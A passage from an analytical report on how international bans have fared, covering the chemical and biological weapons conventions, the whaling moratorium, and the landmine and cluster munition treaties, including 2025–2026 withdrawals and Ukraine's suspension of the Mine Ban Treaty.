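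Neither these measures nor Western sanctions and air strikes made the Syrian government comply. After Bashar al-Assad's fall, the new government promised to cooperate fully with the inspectors, according to SIPRI. In July 2026 the OPCW's council restored Syria's rights by consensus, on a proposal sponsored by 66 countries, according to SANA's *OPCW restores Syria’s rights and privileges with broad international support* (2026). In November the OPCW praised the authorities for dealing with the chemical weapons left over from Assad's rule, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*. On 26 November the government announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile, as Shatta (2026) reported for the state news agency in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*.

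While Assad was in power, the inspectors removed most of Syria's large chemical arsenal during a civil war. They also kept recording gaps in the country's declaration, which gave their successors a list of things to look for. But they could not force the government to give up what it was determined to keep.

### Novichok

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died after handling a perfume bottle that contained the same poison. It was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical.

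Novichoks were not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists in 2018. In November 2019 the parties added two families of them and some related chemicals, the first change they had made to the lists. It took effect in June 2020. The convention has a simplified procedure for such changes, which bind all parties without new ratifications, much like an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol. Russia accepted the additions and had proposed some of them.

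Two months after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent similar to the newly listed ones but not on the list. It was still illegal as a weapon, but the episode shows how easily a skilled chemist can make an agent that a list doesn't cover.

Individual governments imposed most of the penalties on Russia. More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats after the Salisbury attack, and Britain added more sanctions in July 2026 against seven scientists and two laboratories. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) connects them to the Salisbury poison and to a chemical believed to have killed Navalny in prison in 2024. Within the OPCW, Russia lost its council seat in a 2023 election. The members have not suspended its rights as they did Syria's, and nobody has demanded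 a challenge inspection.

The war in Ukraine has brought further charges. *Weapons of mass destruction*, from the Global Challenges Foundation, says that the OPCW has found evidence of repeated use of riot-control agents such as tear gas. Police may use these agents, but armies may not use them as a method of warfare. Dutch and German intelligence agencies accuse Russia of using a wider range of chemicals. *The Use of Riot Control Agents* (University of Navarra, 2026) notes that Russia denies the allegations. *Russia’s Normalization of Chemical Weapons Use as a Future International Challenge*, from the Israeli security institute INSS, warns that such use is becoming normal.

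So far, the evidence fits repeated violation of the ban better than open rejection of it. Syria and Russia have both denied using chemical weapons, and neither has argued that states should be free to use them. But repeated use by a major power that faces only moderate consequences could still weaken the norm by persuading other states that the ban applies mainly to weak ones.

### The biological negotiations in 2026

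The biological convention's parties returned to the question of verification in 2022, when they set up a Working Group to strengthen the treaty. It has to make recommendations on seven subjects:

- cooperation and aid for peaceful biology
- advances in science and technology
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national laws to carry out the treaty
- help for states that suffer a biological attack
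- organisation, staff and money

The most concrete plans so far are for a scientific advisory body and a system to channel aid. Delegations have kept the texts of the two plans closely parallel because many developing countries care most about aid, while others give priority to the scientific body.

Controls on transfers have divided the parties for decades. The treaty forbids them to help anyone make biological weapons, but also entitles them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves which sales are too risky. Some importing countries, including Iran, want a way to challenge refusals. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, lists this among the most contested issues.

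The ozone treaty largely avoids this dispute because it restricts trade with non-members, so joining improves a country's access to goods. Export controls on biological equipment can also restrict sales to treaty members. A supplier may therefore refuse to sell a fermenter to a developing country that complies fully, which reduces the benefit of membership.

Other disputes are about procedure or national policy. In August 2026 the United States questioned references to legally binding verification and objected to letting non-parties, such as the European Union, pay into an aid fund. Iran and Russia had raised objections at earlier sessions. Since 2022, Russia's refusal to accept the rules for observers has reduced the treaty's annual meetings to formalities. CBW Events (2025) reports that about a dozen delegations spoke at the December 2025 meeting and none explicitly supported the Russian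 position, but Russia could block the rules without their support.

By the end of the August session, delegations had agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft report's text, either formally or in informal talks. That figure overstates their progress, because agreement on each paragraph counts only if the parties adopt the whole report, and the remaining passages include some of the hardest. The report would set up another group to discuss what verification checks might be possible and whether they could be legally binding, but it would not create inspectors.

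The Working Group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish its work. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told delegates that the treaty still has no way to verify compliance. An annual meeting the following week is due to set dates for the Tenth Review Conference in 2027, which will decide what to do with any recommendations the group makes. The conference after that is not due until 2032, so the chairman has looked for measures that the 2027 conference could put into effect immediately.

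Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August that he was optimistic but that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) adds that some delegates have begun to wonder about using another forum. One candidate is the Geneva Protocol, whose ban on use could support investigations of alleged attacks. It has no clause on peaceful exchange, so negotiators there could avoid balancing a scientific body against an aid system.

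### Has the biological ban eroded?

The biological weapons ban is still gaining members. Nine states have joined since 2017, and the Implementation Support Unit counted 189 parties in 2025. No government claims a right to possess biological weapons. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* describes a strong norm that states have struggled to turn into effective institutions. The treaty's text has not changed since 1972, and its definition has kept the ban's scope from shrinking. On these measures, the ban has neither tightened nor eroded.

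Compliance is much harder to judge. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, argues that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared and that the treaty deserves much of the credit. But many armies might have done without these weapons even without a treaty, because germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that releases them. The treaty did not restrain the Soviet Union, which expanded its programme after signing.

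The chemical weapons ban has more proven violations than the biological weapons ban, even though only the chemical ban has inspectors. This is poor evidence against inspections, because a gas attack leaves victims and chemical traces, while a secret biological weapons programme may leave nothing for outsiders to find. Governments also have more reason to cheat on the chemical ban, since chemical weapons are more useful on a battlefield.

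Technology could weaken the biological ban even if no state leaves it. Without inspections, outsiders depend heavily on leaks and defectors, and a large programme has more people who might talk. Suppose each worker has a 1 in 500,000 chance of exposing a programme in a given year. The chance that a programme with N workers comes to light within 15 years is roughly

1 − e^(−15N/500,000)

The risk of exposure is 59 percent for a programme of 30,000 people, about the size of Biopreparat, and less than 1 percent for one of 300. SIPRI says that AI, synthetic biology and laboratory automation are making the life sciences faster and more accessible. If a few hundred people can now do what once took thousands, a government can cheat with much less risk of exposure than in 1975, under the same rules. A small programme would also be harder for inspectors to detect, but the parties have no inspection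 system to improve.

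## Case history: the whaling moratorium

Norway, Japan and Iceland openly hunt whales commercially and publish how many they kill. Secrecy therefore weakens the whaling moratorium much less than it weakens the biological weapons ban. The moratorium is weak because the main whaling countries never accepted it and the treaty gave them legal ways to avoid it.

### The 1946 convention

The preamble to the 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling calls for conserving whales to "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry" (Centre for International Law, *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling*, 1946). The governments that signed it wanted whaling to continue, and whaling governments still cite that line.

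The detailed rules are in a Schedule, an annex with the same legal force as the treaty. It sets out which whales members may hunt, where, when and how many. The International Whaling Commission, in which each member has one vote, can change the Schedule by a three-quarters majority, not counting abstentions. Members don't have to ratify the change, so the Commission can act as fast as the ozone treaty's parties do when they make an adjustment.

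Unlike an adjustment, a change to the Schedule does not bind a government that objects within 90 days. One objection also gives the other members more time to object, so no government has to accept a limit that a competitor has just refused. Records at the University of Oregon show that France objected in 1949 and no other government followed. Without the right to object, the whaling countries would probably not have let other governments vote on their industry. But the same right meant that any limit strict enough to hurt the fleets it was meant for could fail to bind them.

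### How the early quotas failed

The Commission began with a yearly quota of 16,000 "blue whale units" for the Antarctic, where most large-scale whaling took place. One unit equalled one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. The fleets could fill the quota with a single species or any mixture.

Counting all species together under one quota was a mistake. A fleet that hunted only blue whales would have gone out of business as the whales became scarce. Under the common quota, ships could stay in business by hunting fin whales and still shoot every blue whale they came across. The countries also shared the quota, so each company bought faster ships to catch as much as it could before the season closed.

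By the 1950s scientists were warning that the quota was too high, but cutting it required the consent of the whaling countries. Norway and the Netherlands left the International Whaling Commission in 1959 in a dispute over quotas, though both soon returned. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) puts the catch at nearly 70,000 whales a year in the 1960s and an estimated 2.9 million in total over much of the twentieth century. Biologists later estimated that whalers had reduced Antarctic blue whales from about 239,000 to a few hundred by the early 1970s.

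Soviet fleets reported killing 2,710 humpbacks in the southern hemisphere between 1947 and 1973, but former Soviet scientists revealed in the 1990s that the real number was more than 48,000. For most of that period the Commission had no international observers on the ships, so lower quotas alone would not have saved the humpbacks.

### The vote of 1982

In 1972 a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. The Commission voted on the idea the same year, and only four members supported it.

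Supporters then brought new voting members into the Commission. Any country can join the convention, even if it has never hunted whales, and membership more than doubled over the following decade. The new members included Switzerland and several small island states. Campaign groups encouraged some of them to join and reportedly helped to pay their fees. In July 1982 the Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero, starting with the 1985/86 Antarctic season and the 1986 coastal season. The vote was 25 to 7, with five abstentions, and the proposal needed 24 votes to pass.

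The moratorium therefore came about differently from most bans. In the ten-state example, each state that joins gives something up in return for what the others give up. Most of the governments that voted for the moratorium had no whaling industry to lose, so nearly all the losses fell on a minority. Members of that minority could object, and Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union did.

The text also committed the Commission to assess the ban's effects on whale stocks by 1990 at the latest and to consider setting other catch limits. Whaling countries took this to mean that the ban was temporary.

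### American fishing sanctions

The whaling convention had no penalty for objecting, but American law did. The 1979 Packwood-Magnuson Amendment required the government to cut a country's fishing allowance in American waters by at least half if it found that the country was undermining the convention. The older Pelly Amendment also let the president ban fish imports from such a country.

Japan's catch off Alaska was worth far more than its whaling. According to Statista's *Whaling no end in sight*, Japanese whalers killed 5,519 whales in the 1985/86 season under Japan's objection to the moratorium, and Japan withdrew the objection after the United States threatened its fishing access. In a 1984 deal, Japan had agreed to stop commercial whaling by 1988, and the United States had agreed not to cut Japan's fishing allowance. Conservation groups sued to force the cut, but the Supreme Court upheld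 the deal five to four in 1986. The United States did halve the Soviet Union's fishing allowance in 1985, and Soviet commercial whaling ended in 1987.

The threat to cut foreign fishing allowances was credible because carrying it out would have done the United States almost no harm. American fishing companies wanted the fish, so taking it from foreign fleets was popular at home. For the same reason, the threat did not last. The government was already giving more of the catch to American boats, and by 1988 Japan's allowance was zero whatever it did about whales, so there was nothing left to cut. The United States could still ban fish imports, but that would have hurt American buyers and risked a trade dispute. In 1993 officials formally found that Norway was undermining the moratorium, but President Bill Clinton did not ban its fish.

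### Three legal ways round the ban

Norway kept its objection to the moratorium, so the zero catch limit has never bound it and its commercial hunt breaks no rule. Norway had killed about 2,000 minke whales a year before the moratorium, according to EIA. It then hunted for a few years under scientific permits and resumed commercial whaling in 1993 with a catch of 157. The catch peaked at over 700 in 2014.

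Japan had given up its objection and instead used Article VIII of the convention, which lets each government issue permits to kill as many whales as it chooses for scientific research. The carcasses must be processed as far as practicable. Japan started its first Antarctic research programme in 1987 and sold the meat. By Statista's count, it killed 17,637 whales under such permits up to 2019.

Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010 over its research whaling programme. The court considered whether the programme's design and size were reasonable for its stated research aims, not whether Japan's motives were scientific or commercial. In March 2014 it ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the design and size were not reasonable. Japan had planned to kill about 850 minke whales a year without seriously considering greater use of non-lethal methods, and it kept similar aims even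 when it caught far fewer whales than planned.

Japan obeyed the judgment by cancelling that programme and killing no whales in the Antarctic the following season. In 2015 it started a new programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year. It also withdrew its consent to the court's jurisdiction over disputes about living marine resources, so Australia could not easily sue again. In 2016 the Commission tried to tighten its review of research permits, as the South China Morning Post's *World body moves to curtail Japan’s ‘science’ whaling* reports, but the clause still gave each government the final say over its own permits.

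Iceland had voted against the moratorium but did not object in time. It left the Commission in 1992 and returned in 2002 with a reservation, claiming the exemption it had missed in 1982. Many members protested, but the Commission accepted Iceland's return by a single vote. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006. A country that misses the deadline for objecting can therefore leave and rejoin on new terms, provided enough other members prefer to have it as a member.

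EIA's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) estimates that the three countries killed more than 44,000 whales between 1986 and August 2024.

### Why nobody can loosen the ban

A stock of minke whales may be large enough to hunt safely even if blue whales are still rare. In the early 1990s the Commission's scientists worked out a formula for setting safe limits. In simplified form, it is

catch limit = 3 × μ × (D − 0.54) × N

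N is the present number of whales, D is that number as a share of the original stock, and μ is an allowance for how quickly the stock can grow. If D is 0.54 or less, the catch limit is zero. For a stock of 100,000 whales at 70 percent of its original size, with μ at 0.02, the limit is 960 whales a year, or about 1 percent of the stock. The full version also lowers the limit when whale counts are uncertain.

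The scientists recommended the formula unanimously, but the Commission hesitated, and in 1993 the chairman of its scientific committee resigned in protest. The Commission accepted the formula in 1994 but said it would not use it until members had agreed on inspectors and observers. Negotiations over this had reached an impasse by 2007. Talks on a wider compromise failed in 2010, and Japan said a main obstacle was the demand that it end its Antarctic whaling.

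Setting a catch limit above zero takes a three-quarters vote, just as setting it to zero did. A ban that passes with 75 percent of the votes starts with at most 25 percent against it, so opponents have to persuade at least half of all the voting members to change sides. According to IISD, Japan proposed in 2018 to set catch limits again and create a Sustainable Whaling Committee to recommend them. The proposal lost by 41 votes to 27, and it would have needed 51 to pass. Japan left the International Whaling Commission the following June.

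Critics conclude that a ban needs a workable way to loosen as well as to tighten. Otherwise, a government that thinks the original reason for the ban no longer applies can only evade it or leave. Japan evaded the moratorium for thirty years before leaving the International Whaling Commission.

Defenders of the supermajority rule have a strong reply in the Commission's voting history. In 2006 the whaling countries and their allies, many of them developing countries that had received Japanese aid, won a 33–32 vote for a declaration in favour of "normalizing" the Commission. If a simple majority could have changed the Schedule, the moratorium might have ended then. Making the ban easier to loosen would also have increased the incentive to recruit friendly members, which both sides had already shown they could do.

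A better review clause alone would not have solved the problem. The moratorium already had a review clause, and the scientists produced the formula it called for. But by then many governments opposed commercial whaling even where it posed no danger to the stock. The Commission handles indigenous subsistence hunts without much trouble. In 2024 it renewed the catch limits for these hunts for six years "without rancor or debate", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, after its scientists had found that the hunts would not harm the stocks. Members can evidently follow scientific advice about killing whales when they accept the purpose of the hunt. A clause that reopens a ban once a danger has passed will work only if most members still see the ban as a response to that danger.

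The Commission lost an important member when Japan left, but the departure did less damage than it might have because Japan then killed fewer whales. A country outside the convention cannot claim the convention's right to issue scientific permits, and Japan stopped hunting in the Antarctic on leaving. Its research programmes had allowed for 637 whales a year, while its commercial fleet killed 293 in 2025, all closer to Japan.

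The deadlock also leaves each whaling country to set its own limits and police itself. If the members had agreed on the inspection scheme, foreign observers could now be checking catches. In 2023, Norway stopped requiring its boats to carry automatic monitoring devices, and EIA says that nobody has monitored the hunt since.

### The treaty's effect and the fall in demand

The 44,000 whales killed since 1986 average about 1,100 a year, less than 2 percent of the annual catch in the 1960s. This comparison overstates the moratorium's effect, because the industry had shrunk long before the ban began. Britain and the Netherlands gave up Antarctic whaling in the early 1960s, when there were too few whales left to pay for the fleets. Vegetable oils had replaced whale oil in margarine and soap. By the early 1980s the world catch was below 20,000 a year, partly because the Commission had finally started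 to set separate, lower quotas for each stock.

The best evidence that the moratorium worked is how quickly catches fell at the end. The International Whaling Commission's *Total catches* shows that in the 1985/86 season Japan and the Soviet Union, both hunting under objection, killed 4,969 minke whales in the Antarctic. Two seasons later the commercial catch there was zero, and Japan killed about 270 for research. Demand for whale meat does not collapse in two years, so the moratorium and the American threats probably stopped this hunt, though their effects are hard to separate because the United States was enforcing the Commission's decision.

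Demand now limits whaling more than the moratorium does. Norway raised its own quota from 1,000 minke whales in 2023 to 1,641 in 2026, but its whalers killed only 418 in 2026, according to the charity Marine Connection. The moratorium doesn't explain why three-quarters of the quota went unused. Mongabay's *Iceland plans to resume whale hunting this summer* (2026) reports that Iceland's one active whaling company was allowed to kill up to 209 fin whales a year but hunted none in 2024 or 2025. People in Japan ate about 230,000 tonnes of whale meat in 1962. ORCA's *Japan's 2025 whaling season* puts production in 2025 at 1,530 tonnes, against an industry target of 2,000.

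The ban itself may have caused some of the fall in demand, since a generation of Japanese consumers grew up with little whale meat in the shops. The treaty on trade in endangered species, CITES, also bars most international sales of whale products. Norway, Iceland and Japan have exempted themselves from several of its listings, but they can export to hardly anyone except one another.

EIA (2025) argues that symbolism and nationalism keep the industry alive in all three countries, since few people want the meat. If so, foreign pressure may prolong whaling by making it a matter of national pride. That would also help explain why Japan spent so much diplomatic effort on a product few of its citizens buy.

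The recovery of whales is an equally imperfect measure of the moratorium's effect. About 50,000 humpbacks now migrate past Australia, according to The Queenslander's *‘Not all good news’ amid whale conservation anniversary* (2026). But in 1963 the Commission had already banned hunting humpbacks in the southern hemisphere, and the illegal Soviet catch had largely ended by the early 1970s. The moratorium did more for minke whales, which the fleets were still hunting in large numbers in the 1980s. Half of the 14 great whale species remain endangered or vulnerable, according to WWF's *Forty years after the commercial whaling ban*, and they also face dangers from fishing nets, ships and climate change that a hunting ban does not address.

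### Whaling in 2026

| Country | Legal position | Latest catch | Limit it set itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Member; objected in 1982 | 418 minke whales in 2026 | 1,641 |
| Japan | Left in 2019 | 293 fin, Bryde's, sei and minke whales in 2025 | About 370 |
| Iceland | Member; reservation since 2002 | 80 fin whales by mid-September 2026 | 150 fin and 168 minke whales |

The Commission met in Hobart, Australia, from late September to 2 October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda, backed by Palau, Togo and two Caribbean neighbours, proposed a programme for the "sustainable use" of whales that would have opened a path back to commercial hunting. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026) reports that Grenada withdrew the proposal on the last day. The campaign group OceanCare, in *IWC70*, attributes the withdrawal to strong opposition from other members,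 and adds that Antigua and Barbuda then tried and failed to block the budget.

Opponents of whaling could not change the Schedule either. Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay have sought a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic since the late 1990s. In 2022 the whaling countries' allies walked out to prevent a vote on it. Kämmerer's *Blog zur IWC-Tagung 2026* (2026) reports that the proposal failed by one vote in 2024. In Hobart it fell four votes short, and taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* (2026) reports that two supporters, Finland and Luxembourg, were absent. The three-quarters rule has protected the moratorium, but it also lets a minority block additions to it.

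Change is more likely in Iceland. Its whalers went back to sea in June 2026 under five-year licences from an earlier government. In September the present government, which has a majority in parliament, announced that in February 2027 it would submit a bill for a permanent ban, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Iceland to Push Whaling Ban, Leaving Norway and Japan Isolated* (2026). The Star's *Iceland's last whaling company shrugs off threat of permanent ban* (2026) reports that the company expects to survive this attempt, as it did earlier ones. Iceland also has an incentive outside the Commission to stop, because it could not join the European Union while hunting whales commercially, as Brussels Signal's *iceland resumes whale hunt after two year pause* (2026) notes. Even if the bill passes, Iceland's reservation will stand until a government withdraws it, so a later parliament could repeal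 the law and allow whaling again without breaking the convention.

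## Case history: landmines and cluster munitions

The whaling treaty let its members, including the whaling countries, opt out of rules by objecting to them. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines allowed no such objections, but the countries with the most mines stayed out of it.

### How Canada got round the consensus rule

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes close, whether that person is a soldier or a child, and it can stay live for decades after a war. In 1980 governments agreed to limit where armies could lay such mines. Erickson's *Changing History?* describes those rules as full of loopholes and having few members. The major powers blamed careless armies and guerrillas for the harm, and some governments thought that mines that destroy themselves would solve the problem.

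Strengthening the 1980 rules required consensus, so any country that wanted to keep its mines could block a ban. A review conference in 1996 failed to agree on one. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 governments in Ottawa and invited them to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts. A core group of governments that wanted a total ban then organised talks outside the United Nations, working with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of charities. Victims told their stories, and retired commanders argued that mines were unreliable and had little strategic value.

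The United States wanted exceptions, especially for Korea, and tried to keep the negotiations in a United Nations forum where it had a veto. The organisers refused both. The United States and Russia attended the preparatory meetings only as observers, and China stayed away.

In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Treaty. It needed ratification by any 40 states, and it entered into force in March 1999, sooner after signing than any earlier multilateral arms treaty. The nuclear test ban, which is a year older, is still not in force because it needs ratification by specific states, some of which have not ratified it.

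Canada and its partners got a total ban quickly because they went ahead without the main military powers. Russia alone still has about 26.5 million anti-personnel mines, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025*. But waiting longer would probably not have brought Russia into the ban. Talks that needed its consent had already produced weak rules, and Russia could have kept blocking stronger ones.

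### The terms

Parties promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten, though the other parties can extend the ten-year deadline. They may keep a small number of mines for training deminers. Anti-vehicle mines remain legal, as do devices that a soldier sets off by remote control.

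The treaty has no inspectors. Parties file yearly reports, and a party that suspects another of a violation can ask it for an explanation through the United Nations secretary-general. A meeting of the parties can also send a fact-finding team. In practice, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines does most of the checking, mainly from public information. It says its Monitor is not "a formal inspection regime".

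A party can leave on six months' notice, unless it is at war when the six months end. This rule keeps the ban in force when armies most want mines. It also gives a threatened government a reason to leave early. Suppose that leaving would cost a government 2 in lost goodwill, that mines would be worth 30 to it in a war, and that it sees a 10 percent chance of war. Leaving now is worth

0.1 × 30 − 2 = 1

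If the government could leave on the day war broke out, it would do better to wait, since it would pay the cost only if war came:

0.1 × (30 − 2) = 2.8

The treaty doesn't allow that, so the government leaves while it is still at peace. If it put the chance of war at 5 percent, leaving now would be worth −0.5, so it would stay.

### Results after a quarter of a century

Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Greece and Ukraine are the only parties known to have missed the deadline for destroying their stockpiles and to still hold mines. Greece should have finished in 2008 and had about 261,000 mines left at the end of 2024. Ukraine should have finished in 2010 and reports that it still has 3.4 million, some of them in places that Russia has occupied or bombed. Neither country has faced a penalty under the treaty.

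Clearing land has taken longer. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024, according to Global Rift. (MAG counts at least 65 in its 2026 summary, but that includes other territories and areas where mines are only suspected.) Oman finished in 2025, the first party to do so since 2020 (UN News, 2025), and Croatia followed in early 2026. In 2014 the parties set a goal of finishing everywhere by 2025, but only five finished between then and October 2025. Work continues at a fair pace. Deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 mines in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

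Recorded casualties fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, then rose again as wars spread. Corbett (2025), in *Truly Barbaric Number of People Killed or Maimed by Landmines*, gives a total of 165,724 from 1999 to 2024, or about 6,400 a year. The 6,929 casualties in 2025 were above that average and the most since 2020. ABC News reports that 1,891 of these were in Myanmar, where both sides in the civil war lay mines, and 1,602 were in Syria, where people have been returning to mined land since Assad fell.

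Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes the 2025 total partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines. The European withdrawals could hardly have contributed, because the earliest took effect on 27 December 2025. The total also includes people hurt by unexploded shells and by the home-made mines of armed groups, which cannot join the treaty. The casualty count for factory-made anti-personnel mines is more telling. It reached 1,540 in 2024, three times the 2020 figure and the highest since 2011.

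### Restraint among states that never joined

The campaigners hoped that a total ban would make mines shameful even for governments that refused to sign, and for many years the evidence seemed to support this hope. Erickson found that many powerful states outside the treaty had generally complied with it. Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States stopped making anti-personnel mines without joining. At least nine non-parties, including China and Russia, formally halted exports. From 1999 until late 2024, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines could not conclusively document any transfer between states. Human Rights Watch (2024) credits the treaty with virtually ending the trade.

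The treaty cannot be the only cause, because the United States stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before governments signed it. The apparent drop in stockpiles held by countries outside the treaty is also misleading. The campaign puts their total today at perhaps fewer than 50 million mines, down from its 1999 estimate of about 160 million. But about 105 million of that drop comes from a revised figure for China. The campaign once estimated that China had 110 million mines, and China said in 2014 that it had fewer than 5 million. Nobody outside China knows how many of the 105 million ever existed.

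Votes at the United Nations show how widely governments approve of the ban. In 1997 the General Assembly's yearly resolution in favour of the treaty passed by 142 votes to none, with 18 abstentions. In 2024 it passed by 173 votes to 1, with 14 abstentions and Russia voting against. But governments can vote for the resolution with little commitment to the treaty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland regularly did so before they left the treaty.

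The stigma was weakest where armies were fighting, and it appears to have restrained non-parties mainly when they had little need for the weapon. Myanmar's army has used anti-personnel mines every year since the campaign began reporting in 1999. Russia has laid at least 13 types in Ukraine since 2022. In November 2024 the United States announced it would send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, although President Joe Biden had ruled out such transfers two years earlier. At least 29 countries expressed concern, and the United States announced a second delivery within two weeks.

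### The ban on cluster munitions

Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that open in the air and scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. Many fail to go off and then act much like landmines. Supporters of a ban copied the Ottawa method of negotiating outside the consensus forum and adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008. They compromised more this time, excluding from the convention's definition certain weapons that release fewer than ten explosives, each of which can find a single target and destroy or disable itself if it fails. Countries with advanced industries could therefore keep or develop some alternatives.

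The convention has 112 parties. Mines Action Canada (2026) reports that they have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions and that no state is known to have used, made or transferred any since joining. MAG (2026) reports that deminers cleared more land of these weapons in 2025 than in any earlier year. The parties' compliance partly reflects who joined. Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Poland, which thought they might need cluster munitions against Russia, never joined, and neither did Russia, Ukraine or the United States.

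Outside the convention, use and production are growing. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, more than triple the 2024 total, and 927 of them were in Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) lists evidence of recent production in nine countries, including Poland and Romania.

The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) cites protests by Israel and Cambodia, both non-parties, over the alleged use of cluster munitions against them as evidence of a stigma. Both governments evidently expected the complaint to embarrass their enemies. But Israel has since resumed making cluster munitions under a contract with the US Department of Defense, so it objects more to being attacked with them than to the weapons themselves.

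### The withdrawals

Lithuania was the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention. It gave notice in September 2024 and ceased to be a party in March 2025. Lex International's *Lithuania's withdrawal from the CCM* (2024) explains that the withdrawal clause requires a state to give its reasons in full and bars it from leaving during an armed conflict, including a civil war. The International Committee of the Red Cross said that no state had previously left a global humanitarian treaty.

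Less than two weeks after that exit took effect, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the landmine treaty as well. Finland announced on 1 April that it planned to leave too.

| State | Notice | Exit took effect | Earlier view of its armed forces | Stated plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | December 2024: no current need to leave | Acquire mines |
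| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | January 2024: other weapons work better | Acquire mines |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | – | Produce mines |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | 2022: mines not a critical capability | Produce mines |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | – | Produce mines |

In October 2024 Finland joined the other Nordic countries in reaffirming its commitment to the treaty. Six months later it was preparing to leave. Its prime minister said that Finland faced no immediate military threat but wanted to be able to prepare for a change. This reasoning is consistent with knowing that a government cannot leave the treaty once a war has started.

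### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not withdraw because it was already at war. On 18 July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation until the war ended. The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) cited military analysts who thought abandoning the ban could help Ukraine slow Russian advances. Ukraine's foreign ministry said Russia had gained "an asymmetric advantage" by using mines on a mass scale.

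The Ukrainian government bases its legal argument on a rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. In 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against Ukraine. The government says that it relied on this promise when it joined the landmine treaty, and that the Russian invasion removed the basis for its consent.

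The International Campaign to Ban Landmines replies that the treaty was meant for war. It applies under any circumstances, allows no reservations and delays withdrawal until the fighting stops. If a party could suspend the treaty because an enemy had invaded, the limit on wartime withdrawal would be pointless. This is a strong objection, but the campaign's other argument, that the rule on changed circumstances does not apply during armed conflict, is less certain. Under the article it cites, the Vienna Convention does not prejudge how the outbreak of hostilities affects a treaty, so the question remains open. Ukraine cannot argue that Russia broke the landmine treaty first, because Russia never joined it.

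Other governments have objected too. Switzerland decided to object in October 2025 (Counter-IED Report, *Clearing the Mines 2025*, 2025). Mine Action Review, a research group, considers Ukraine's use of mines and its attempted suspension grave breaches (ReliefWeb, *Clearing the Mines 2025*, 2025).

Ukraine began acting against the Mine Ban Treaty before it claimed the right to do so. It accepted American mines in late 2024, and that December Ukrainian volunteers were raising money to make 10,000 more with 3D printers. In April 2025, Ukraine still stated in its official report to the other parties that nobody in the country made them.

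The other parties could have penalized Ukraine by withholding aid for mine clearance. Foreign donors gave Ukraine US$252 million for clearance and related work in 2024, a third of all such aid worldwide. But withholding this money would have left Russian mines in Ukrainian fields and hurt the people the treaty is supposed to protect. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, the parties could restrict a violator's trade without adding to the damage they wanted to prevent.

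### Why the five states left

Russia's neighbours left the treaty in 2025, after the invasion of Ukraine made them think war with Russia was more likely. Russia had never joined the treaty, so its absence alone cannot explain why they left when they did. The combination of a rival outside the treaty and a higher risk of war fits the pattern of exits well. No party outside the region has withdrawn, so governments elsewhere still seem to believe in the ban.

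The five may also have come to see mines as more useful, though this is harder to establish. In January 2024 Latvia's commander said that landmines did little against mechanised infantry and that soldiers would have to watch the minefields around the clock. In December 2024 Estonia's commander told parliament that the country could defend itself without leaving the treaty. Three months later both countries' defence ministers recommended leaving. Military opinion could have shifted as officers studied the fighting in Ukraine, where Russian troops often attack on foot in small groups and drones can monitor a minefield. Finland did carry out a review before deciding, but it has not published the results.

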